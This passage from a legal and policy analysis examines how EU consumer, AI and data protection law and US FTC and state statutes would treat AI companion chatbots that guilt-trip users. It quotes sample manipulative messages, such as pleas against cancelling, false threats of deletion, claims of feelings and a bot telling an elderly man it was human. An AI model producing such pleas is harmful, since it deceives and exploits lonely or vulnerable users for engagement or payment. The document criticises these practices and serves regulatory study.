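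The directive's preamble gives courts a good reason to follow the wording of the rule, though they could look past it to the rule's purpose. The listed practices are the only ones that authorities may condemn without assessing the individual case, and traders need to know in advance what they are. A court that treated a fictional character as a trader would in effect be adding to the list. These inferences from the text show that small changes in the message can alter the result.

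| Message to a user who is cancelling | Does item 30 cover it? | Other possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Our small team will lose their jobs without subscribers like you." | Probably, if renewing counts as buying | Aggressive practice |
| The character says "The people who made me will be out of work." | Probably, on the same condition, since the company is speaking through its product | Aggressive practice |
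| "I'll be so lonely without you." | Probably not | Misleading or aggressive practice |
| "If you cancel, I'll be deleted forever." | Probably not | Misleading action, if the company keeps the character |
| "Renew tonight or I'll be gone tomorrow." | Probably not | Item 7, which bans false claims that an offer is about to end |

### A cancelled subscription

Suppose a man pays €15 a month for an AI companion called Mia. After eight months he opens his account page and presses "cancel." The app takes him back to the chat, where Mia writes that she will be alone in the dark and will disappear if he cancels. Two options appear below her message: a bright button marked "Stay with Mia" and a line of grey text marked "Abandon her." He stays, and pays another €45 before cancelling three months later.

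The transactional decision is easy to identify because the man kept a product instead of using his right to end the contract. The regulator therefore does not have to argue about whether time spent chatting counts as economic.

The claim that Mia will disappear is probably the best basis for a case, since the company's own records can disprove it. If cancelling only moves the account to a free version, or the company stores the character in case the customer returns, the claim is false and concerns a main characteristic of the product. The claim that Mia will be alone in the dark is harder to assess, because it depends on what the system is and on who has to prove such a claim.

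The directive tolerates ordinary advertising exaggeration, such as a car advertisement that says the engine "loves" mountain roads, which deceives no one. The company might argue that nobody takes Mia's message literally either. But it has spent eight months encouraging the man to take what she writes seriously, and the message appears when he is about to stop paying.

The regulator could also call the practice aggressive. The plea interrupts a cancellation, the buttons make leaving look cruel, and the man's attachment gives the company leverage that a bank offering insurance lacks. Suppose he had also told Mia that his wife died in the spring. Exploiting such a misfortune counts against a trader only if the trader knows about it, and the company could point out that no employee had read the chat. That defence would be weak if the company had fed the chat history into the model that wrote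 the plea.

The regulator would still need evidence that the plea was likely to change the average user's decision, and the existing research is mixed. Manipulative replies lengthened conversations in the farewell experiments, but people who read an emotional plea in a transcript were more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. The company could cite the second result to argue that pleading drives customers away, but those people were reacting to an imaginary company and had no companion of their own to lose.

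The company's records would be better evidence for either side. Many companies test different versions of a cancellation screen, and comparing how many customers cancel with and without the plea would come close to settling whether it affects cancellations. A company that kept the plea after such a test would have trouble arguing that it made no difference.

No authority would call €45 significant harm under the AI Act unless the man was very poor, but under the UCPD the amount does not decide whether the practice is lawful. Member states must also ensure that consumers harmed by an unfair practice have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

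The case would be much weaker if Mia had made the same plea at bedtime, when the man was only closing the app. The regulator would then have to rely on the Commission's non-binding view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

### Why the Digital Services Act reaches few chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems better suited to the bedtime plea. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not those decisions are economic. But it applies only to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, whereas a chatbot's replies normally go to one person.

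Some companion services might still qualify as platforms. An app that lets users publish characters for strangers to talk to is spreading content to the public, at least through its gallery of characters. Snapchat, which offers My AI, is clearly a platform. A regulator could argue that the chat is part of the platform's interface.

Article 25(2) would then exclude practices that the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers. Mia's plea against cancelling is a commercial practice, so consumer law would apply instead of Article 25 even if her maker ran a platform. The exception also weakens the case against the bedtime plea, because Article 25 covers less manipulation the more broadly courts interpret "transactional decision" under the UCPD.

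Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) conclude that the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent harmful design. But according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms. This is partly true of the guilt-tripping companion, since the UCPD probably covers a plea against cancelling, but a regulator would still have to prove separately for each product that the plea distorts consumers' behaviour.

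### What data protection law adds

The GDPR requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets fairness to mean that companies should not process data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading, and should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. Its guidelines on deceptive design in social media include "emotional steering," which covers wording that makes users feel guilty about a choice. One chapter of the guidelines covers users who are trying to leave a platform.

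The fairness requirement does not depend on a purchase, so a data protection authority could examine a free companion chatbot without asking whether the user made a transactional decision. It must find something unfair in how the company uses personal data, which is easiest when the chatbot's plea to stay is personalized. If a user has confided that her father left without saying goodbye, and the chatbot mentions this when she tries to log off, the company has used her confidence against her. An authority would find it harder to call the processing unfair if the chatbot said a stock line such as "You're leaving already?", which uses hardly any data about her.

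Companion chats also contain a good deal of information about users' health and sex lives, which companies may generally process only with explicit consent or on another narrow ground. A user who consented to a chatbot remembering her depression so that it could support her has not clearly consented to the company using that information to sell her upgrades.

The best-known data protection case against an AI companion began in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority highlighted the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing users' data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and lacking effective age checks. The authority did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone, so the case did not test the legal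 limits on manipulative design.

The decision is therefore a weak precedent for a case about emotional cues, but it shows how an authority might proceed. Missing age checks and a poor privacy notice are visible from outside the company. To show that a character's affection was unfair, the authority would have needed to know how Luka used its users' conversations and how this affected the users.

### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

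The Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative design beyond the online platforms covered by Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. Article 10(1) of the Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers," or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording resembles Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. A companion app would therefore be covered even if it is not a platform.

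The word "otherwise" makes the ban's threshold uncertain. It may imply that deception and manipulation are ways of distorting economic behaviour, so a regulator would have to connect each of them to a transactional decision, as under the UCPD. Alternatively, an interface that is likely to deceive may breach the article whether or not it affects any decision. This matters for an AI companion that claims to have feelings, because its professions of love are not tied to a particular choice. On the second reading, a regulator could act on the false impression alone.

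A company might also argue that a sentence generated by a language model is content, not part of an interface. This argument would be reasonable for a single odd reply but less convincing if a chatbot pleaded with users to stay every time they said goodbye, because Article 10 covers how a trader operates an interface as well as how it designs one.

The proposal would keep the old blacklist, including item 30, and add a new part for digital practices. A leaked draft listed ten such practices, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese press summary from 东方财富网. Most concern prices, stock levels, pre-ticked boxes and confusing wording, but four could apply to AI companions.

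| Pattern in the leaked draft | How a companion app might use it |
|---|---|
| Making a service much harder to cancel than to join | The app sends users back to the chat when they press "cancel" |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | The option to leave reads "Abandon her" |
| Repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have made | The character pleads again on each screen |
| Faking notifications that someone has contacted the user | The phone displays "Mia sent you a message" when there is no message |

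The first two patterns would pose a serious legal risk to Mia's maker, and a regulator could invoke them without evidence about the average consumer. The fourth is less certain, because if the app has generated a message from Mia, the notification is accurate unless "someone" means a person.

The leaked list did not include emotional pleading as such. In a February position paper, European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had asked for Annex I to prohibit "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making" (EDRi, 2026). This would cover far more companion messages than the pattern about wrong choices, but a regulator would have to decide whether a message was manipulative, which would bring back some of the case-by-case assessment that a blacklist is meant to avoid.

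Article 10(3) of the proposal would let the Commission extend the digital part of the blacklist without new legislation. The Commission could not reword item 30 to include fictional characters, but it could later add a separate, narrower digital item about characters that claim they will suffer. A company might challenge that addition in court, since only Parliament and the Council may decide the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including non-digital practices.

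### Users whose circumstances make them vulnerable

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, keep age and credulity, and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." Sibony and colleagues approve of recognizing that people can be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not only because they belong to a category.

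The new wording would help some companion users whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out. A woman whose husband died three months ago has suffered a specific misfortune, and a regulator could plausibly show that it impaired her judgement. Someone in love with an AI companion might also qualify if the attachment was overwhelming, because the text does not exclude circumstances that the product helped create.

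Ordinary loneliness would probably not meet a test that depends on the gravity of the user's situation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists loneliness, exhaustion and money worries among the situations that change how people respond to commercial pressure. According to the paper, companies can infer these weaknesses and adapt to them. A company that runs a companion chatbot hardly needs to infer loneliness, because users tell the chatbot when they are lonely. The test could therefore fail to cover a company that knows when a mildly lonely person is most likely to pay.

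According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal is narrower. The general ban might have covered this practice, whereas Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health information. An AI companion that advertised upgrades to users because they had mentioned depression could breach Article 12, while one that targeted users who kept writing after midnight might not.

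### Addictive design and the off switch

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among these features. The leaked draft referred to AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep users interacting, a description that fits AI companions that guilt-trip their users.

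Article 17 would mainly require companies to let users turn these features off, and would not ban them for adults. The Commission considered making companies switch them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept and cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents are not a representative sample of the public, since people with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation.

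An off switch is easier to design for autoplay than for a companion, because a user who turns off autoplay still has the videos. Turning off everything that simulates a relationship may leave little of the companion, and a user who has grown fond of the character may feel that the switch would hurt it. A better control would stop the pleas and reproachful notifications but keep the character's warmth. The farewell experiments suggest that this is feasible, since Jessie's ordinary goodbye in the control group was friendly and people left.

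Article 29 of the proposal would prohibit conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A companion that displayed the plea "Please don't turn my feelings off" when the user opened the settings could well breach this article.

Domínguez de Olazábal complains more broadly that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. She also warns that a company could use the off switch as a defence, arguing that it complied with Article 17 by offering the control and that users who left the feature on had chosen it. She wants lawmakers to clarify that a feature with an off switch can still breach Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices. Mia's maker should not be able to defend a false claim about deletion by pointing to a setting that would have stopped it.

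In a statement on the proposal, ITIF (2026) called addictive design "made-up" and argued that the Commission had cited no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction. It also said that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might make books and television addictive. The objection has some force against Article 17, because a regulator would have to distinguish excessive use from enthusiastic use, and a user who spends three hours a night with an AI companion may be content.

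But the objection does not apply to Article 10 or the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, which do not depend on whether anyone is addicted.

### The threshold compared with the AI Act's

The proposal's most useful change for cases about emotional cues may be Article 3(3), which would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe this as consolidating how the UCPD has come to be interpreted. Mia's bedtime plea would then meet the decision requirement under binding law, even if the man paid nothing more. The impact assessment also includes the value of consumers' lost time in its estimate, reported by Domínguez de Olazábal, that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion in losses a year.

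| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | UCPD | Digital Fairness Act (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Everyone | Consumers dealing with traders | Consumers dealing with traders |
| Decision affected | Any decision | Transactional decisions; continued use only by interpretation | Transactional decisions, expressly including continued use |
| Harm required | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely | None | None |
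| Can a regulator skip proof of distortion? | No | Yes, for blacklisted practices | Yes, for blacklisted practices and breaches of the specific digital rules |
| Highest fines | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National limits; in coordinated cross-border cases, a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover where the Commission enforces |

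The law firm Goodwin (2025) observed that chatbots face minimal obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The Act doesn't ban even manipulative chatbots if they are unlikely to do significant harm. Consumer law has a much lower threshold and would cover many of these. Suppose a companion chatbot's pleas keep most users for one extra minute and lead one in fifty to postpone cancelling. It would be very hard to show significant harm to any individual, but a consumer authority could argue that the practice appreciably affects the decision to stay in the chat. The authority would still have to persuade a court that delaying a user's exit by a minute is more than trivial.

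The lower threshold poses less of a risk to the maker of a companion that claims to have feelings. A regulator would still have to isolate the effect of "I love you," unless courts accept the reading of Article 10 under which deception is enough. But the regulator could target the company's advertising more easily than the conversation itself. If an advertisement promised "an AI that truly loves you," the claim would concern the product's main characteristics, and consumers would see it just before deciding whether to subscribe.

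In other cases the AI Act reaches further than consumer law, which applies only between a trader and a consumer. If a town gave isolated pensioners a free AI companion as a public service, the town might not count as a trader. A pensioner who stopped seeing her daughter because the companion begged her to stay would then have a weak claim under the UCPD. The AI Act's ban could still apply, because it covers public authorities and does not require a sale.

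## Deception and disclosure rules, chiefly in the United States

Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to companion chatbots without proof of harm or of a distorted decision. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

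Under the EU AI Act, providers do not have to tell users that they are interacting with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. An app that advertises "your AI girlfriend" could argue that the phrase makes this obvious. The argument is weaker if the app's characters deny being software, or if the app is meant for children, since the Act's preamble says that providers should take account of users' age and disability.

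Article 50(1) requires disclosure only that the user is dealing with an AI. The companion that claims to have feelings could comply by displaying "You are talking to an AI" at the top of the screen, even if the text below told the user that it suffers when he is away. The Act's only disclosure duty about emotions, in Article 50(3), requires businesses that use a system to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, to tell those people about it.

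The United States has no general federal law on manipulative AI design. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, but its members acknowledged that the bill would be hard to pass (MLex, 2026). American cases therefore rely on a general ban on deception and on state statutes.

### The FTC's two tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has separate tests for the deceptive and the unfair practices that Section 5 of its statute prohibits. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if:

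- a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product

A practice can be unfair under the statute even if it involves no falsehood. It must involve a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

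The deception test suits a companion AI that claims to have feelings. "I suffer when you're away" is a representation about the product, and the FTC would not have to prove that the system feels nothing. Its substantiation doctrine requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and the companion's maker has only weak evidence for this one. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, so it could avoid having to isolate the effect of one sentence from everything else the companion does, which is the main obstacle under the AI Act and EU consumer law. The company could still try to rebut that presumption.

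It is harder to decide whether a reasonable consumer would believe the claim, since the company might call "I love you" fiction or a figure of speech. But the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, and it can act if the claim misleads a significant minority. Nearly a quarter of the teenage users in McStay's survey did not say they knew that AI cannot feel, which might be enough to meet that standard.

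Unfairness is a more natural charge than deception against an AI companion that guilt-trips users, because a plea to stay can work without misleading anyone. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But a small harm to many people can be substantial under the statement, a position the European Commission does not accept under the AI Act. If pleas led a million subscribers to pay for one more month at $15, the FTC could count a $15 million injury.

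The company would reply that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, and most people who chatted with Jessie did leave within a couple of minutes. It would also point to the comfort that companions give lonely people. But that comfort comes from the companion itself, and the FTC could ask what the plea adds to it.

### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes Replika, partly over its advertising. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist.

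*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes the complainants' allegation that the bot sends a blurred "romantic" image and that tapping it opens an offer to upgrade. They also allege that Replika promotes the premium version at emotionally or sexually charged moments, much as SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique later found with its invented user Mark. Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

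Some of these allegations are stronger than others. A fake testimonial is deceptive under ordinary principles, and a health claim without evidence nearly always is. The argument about design is harder to make. The complainants contend that humanlike features "deceive users into developing unhealthy attachments," but users can become attached to Replika without being mistaken about what it is. To show deception, the FTC would have to identify something false that the design leads users to believe, most plausibly that the bot cares about them.

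Chow reports two facts that would support a deception claim against Luka, the company behind Replika. Replika's bots keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts, memories and feelings, which a user might take as a record of an inner life. Luka also advertises that users forget they are talking to an AI, so it could hardly argue that nobody takes the illusion seriously.

Later complaints to the FTC have focused on claims that an investigator can check. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked the agency to act against Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over what they called the unlicensed practice of medicine. Truth in Advertising (2026), a watchdog group, challenged the safety claims of another companion app, Shapes. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) raised the case in which a Meta chatbot assured an elderly man that it was a real person, and urged the FTC to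 examine how companions affect at-risk older people. An investigator can look up a therapist's licence, and everyone agrees that a chatbot isn't human. A claim to have feelings is much harder to check, which makes the substantiation doctrine important.

### Study before enforcement

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka. The FTC issued them under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they tell users and parents about their products.

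The answers may include internal tests, which could provide some of the information that outside auditors lack. But the inquiry had not produced a report by June 2026, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that he expected to release one "sometime next year." Ferguson wanted to understand the industry before suing anyone: "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He planned to apply the existing rules on deception, unfairness and false advertising, and expected the companies' answers to show what consumers expect of chatbots. That evidence would be directly relevant to whether a reasonable consumer believes a companion's claims about its feelings.

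The AI cases from Ferguson's tenure that MLex describes concern marketing. Workado settled over its accuracy claims for a tool that detects AI-written text, and DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." Neither case required the FTC to treat a chatbot's words in conversation as the company's representation. The FTC also withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool people had used to generate fake reviews.

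Ferguson has been sceptical of regulating emotion itself. In a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, he urged regulators to "avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses." Following that advice would rule out the Emotional Alignment Design Policy as a basis for law. The FTC could still object to an AI's false claim to have feelings, because doing so requires no view on how users ought to feel.

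The FTC has also had other priorities. In July 2026 it sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, which PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) linked to alleged political bias. A source in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described a new and much broader investigation into AI safety. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the agency's AI policy with its 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed its powers. The FTC would invite the same comparison if it used its unfairness authority against affectionate chatbots.

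### State laws on companions

States have moved faster. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers by June 2026. The table compares five of these laws. The Oregon, Washington and Connecticut laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Notice that the companion is an AI | Claims to be human or sentient | Pleas at goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
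| New York (2025) | All users, at the start and every three hours | No rule | No rule |
| California, SB 243 | Adults, only if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with reminders every three hours | No rule | No rule |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Adults, only if a reasonable person would think it human; minors always, with reminders every three hours | Restricts both, for minors | Restricted for minors |
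| Washington, HB 2225 | All users, at the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Restricts claims to be human, for everyone | Restricted for minors |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Only if a reasonable person would think it human; then always visible, or repeated every three hours (hourly for minors) | Restricts claims to be human, for everyone | Restricted for minors |

Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by WSKG (2025), explained the theory behind New York's AI chatbot law. People who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, he said, and a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it. Researchers have not yet tested whether reminders do this. *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (WSHU, 2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about their new duties when the law took effect in November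 2025.

California considered a similar rule in an earlier version of SB 243, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, required a notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) kept the reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator of a companion sold openly as an AI may therefore not have to tell adult Californians that it is one, although the operator must disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. New York would require the notice even if the app's name identified it as an AI.

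The laws also define companions differently. California and Washington focus on what a system can do, while Oregon focuses on how it behaves (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Under Oregon's definition, a system is a companion only if it remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that professed love but never asked an unprompted emotional question would arguably fall outside Oregon's law. Washington's definition covers any humanlike system that can sustain a relationship over several interactions, which could include a general assistant with memory.

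### Pleas and the words of the statutes

Three of the laws address guilt-tripping by AI companions almost explicitly. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has nearly the same list, but covers only techniques intended to extend the interaction. A company whose model learned to plead with users without anyone planning it might argue that it had no such intent.

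The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the broadest wording. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from answering a minor's goodbye with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, or from trying "otherwise" to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user." The last phrase does not require the distress to be simulated, so it would cover a plea from a system that really was distressed.

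In Washington and Connecticut, the attorney general could build a case largely on transcripts, without showing that the child stayed, paid or came to harm. Oregon's act leaves enforcement to private suits, so a user would also have to show a financial loss or some other injury. Enforcers of the goodbye rules would not have to define dependency, as they would under the EU's proposed KIDS Act. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures (in Connecticut, measures that meet or exceed industry standards), a single plea to stay would not necessarily be a breach. An app that made such pleas in response to a third of all goodbyes would have trouble showing that its measures were adequate.

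The goodbye clauses may not cover the tactic that worked best on Jessie's users. The message "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt, and mainly arouses curiosity. Washington and Connecticut separately restrict statements designed to discourage a minor from taking a break, and those rules might cover it. Oregon restricts rewards that aim to maximize time spent with the companion, but it is doubtful that a teasing sentence counts as a reward.

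Washington and Connecticut also restrict requests for money presented as necessary to continue the relationship. Mia's plea to the man who tried to cancel his subscription fits that description, but these rules protect only minors and he is an adult. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged Washington lawmakers to protect adults too, and to restrict chatbots' use of "I" and "me" as a manipulation technique. The legislature adopted neither proposal. A ban on first-person language would have affected nearly every chatbot, including those that use "I" to explain that they are software.

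*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (Reason Foundation, 2026) objected that the bill's definitions were too vague for companies to know how to comply. That criticism is fair for "excessive praise," which the final act restricts when it is designed to foster attachment or prolong use. It is less fair for the rule on goodbyes, since a company can test for pleas to stay by sending its chatbot farewells and reading the replies.

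### Claims to be sentient

Of the five laws in the table, only Oregon's mentions sentience. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. The act's examples include statements that "explicitly claim that the artificial intelligence companion is sentient or human" and statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user.

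The example of claiming to be sentient fits awkwardly with the general rule, which concerns mistaking an AI for a human, because "I am a sentient AI" tells the user that the speaker is not human. An operator could argue that such a sentence falls outside the rule because the examples only illustrate it. A court might reject this reading because it would give the word "sentient" little effect. Either way, "I missed you today" is not an explicit claim to be sentient, so many of the companion's statements about its feelings would have to be covered under emotional dependence instead.

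Oregon has a second rule that may work better than its explicit ban on claims of sentience, which has no exception for true claims. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from materially misrepresenting its "identity, capabilities or training data" to a minor, including when the minor asks directly. This rule applies only to misrepresentations, and it could cover claims about suffering because the capacity to suffer is arguably a capability.

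A New York bill, S9051B, would go further. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, reported that both houses had passed it and that it was heading to the governor. The bill would prohibit outputs to users under 18 that suggest the AI is human, are deceptive about "the non-sentient nature of the AI companion," imply that the AI has a relationship with the user, or are framed as its personal opinions or emotional appeals. Almost everything a child hears from a companion that claims to have feelings would be unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* adds that the attorney general could bring cases on behalf of harmed users.

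Oregon's law bars AI companions from claiming to be sentient, while the New York bill assumes that no AI companion is sentient. The difference has no practical effect while the evidence for sentience is weak. If that evidence grew stronger, a company could argue in an Oregon court that its system had made no misrepresentation, but under the New York bill it would first have to challenge the bill's assumption.

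Users may be more likely than officials to enforce some of these laws. In California and Oregon, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A teenager whose companion chatbot sent her pleading messages on 100 nights might claim $100,000 in Oregon, if a court counted each plea as a separate violation and accepted that she had suffered an injury. Washington treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law, which also allows private suits. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

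### "This is an AI" and "this AI has no feelings"

The First Amendment limits what American governments can make companies say, but courts are more lenient toward some commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Courts review requirements that fail this test more strictly and often strike them down.

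A requirement to disclose "This is an AI" should survive a legal challenge. The statement is a fact the company knows for certain, and disclosing it prevents a mistake that has led at least one man to set out to meet a chatbot. A company could still challenge the frequency of reminders as burdensome, but a line of text every three hours is a light burden. An hourly interruption in the middle of a story would be easier to challenge.

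A required disclosure that "This AI has no feelings" is much less secure against legal challenge. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court reviewed California's required warning that the weedkiller glyphosate is known to cause cancer. One international agency had classed glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. The court held that the warning was controversial. In 2024 another appeals court refused lenient review to Texas's required health warnings for pornography websites, which described pornography as potentially addictive, because it found the claims too contentious.

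A state could answer that the glyphosate warning reflected a minority scientific view, while a statement that a chatbot has no feelings would reflect the majority view, at least for the chatbots of recent years. Courts do not treat a fact as controversial merely because someone disputes it, and cigarette warnings have survived the industry's objections. The state should win if the warning is for a program as simple as ELIZA.

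The argument weakens as systems become more complex. Whether a system feels anything depends partly on which theory of consciousness is correct, and no laboratory test can currently settle that. A legislature can declare that an AI is not a legal person, as some have, but this does not establish that the AI has no feelings. The *Zauderer* test would therefore become harder to meet as expert opinion divided. Unlike most other rules on emotional cues, the test depends on evidence about the AI.

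A more modest notice, such as "Scientists have not established that this AI has feelings," might survive because it describes the state of knowledge neutrally. It could still fail, though. In the glyphosate case, the court also rejected a version of the warning that mentioned the disagreement among agencies, because it still gave more weight to the state's view. A notice about AI would have to give users a fair impression of expert opinion, and legislators would have to update it as that opinion changes.

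### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The limits on pleas and claims of sentience restrict speech instead of requiring it, so *Zauderer* does not apply to them. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state could probably prohibit a company from falsely threatening on a cancellation screen that the character will disappear. Ordinary conversation with a companion is harder to call commercial. Selling a novel does not make it an advertisement, and a company would argue that the same is true of a chat.

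Before applying First Amendment protection to a chatbot's output, a court has to decide whether that output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued after he became obsessed with a Character.AI bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, and let most of the claims proceed, including one for deceptive and unfair trade practices.

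The ruling is narrow. One trial judge found an argument insufficient at an early stage, but did not decide that chatbots' words lack constitutional protection. No appeal court reviewed the decision, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Settlements compensate families but leave the constitutional question open.

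More lawsuits could force courts to decide whether the words of chatbot characters are protected speech, since the companies being sued have every reason to argue that they are. By June 2026 plaintiffs had filed at least 20 wrongful-death suits against AI companies, according to MLex, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI under laws on data privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* connects the Kentucky case to the wider question of chatbots' psychological harms.

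There are good arguments for and against treating a companion's output as protected speech. Developers choose how a companion should talk, and users value what it writes, much as they value fiction. But nobody at the company may have chosen or even foreseen a particular plea, which makes it harder to identify a speaker whose message the law suppresses. Users' right to receive speech may be the stronger ground for protection, since it does not depend on finding a human author. That argument would be strongest for a 16-year-old who writes a story with a companion whose character is a sentient robot. Oregon's rule has no express exception for fiction.

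If courts treat the output as speech, protecting children will not automatically justify the restrictions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation but did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively. Oregon, Washington and Connecticut would face similar questions about restricting pleas to stay when a user says goodbye. Their best experimental evidence would be that a plea keeps adults in a chat for roughly another minute. A state could reply that a law about one manipulative message burdens speech much less than a ban on a whole class of games, and that a company loses little of value when its product must let a child leave.

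## Designs that lower users' emotional response

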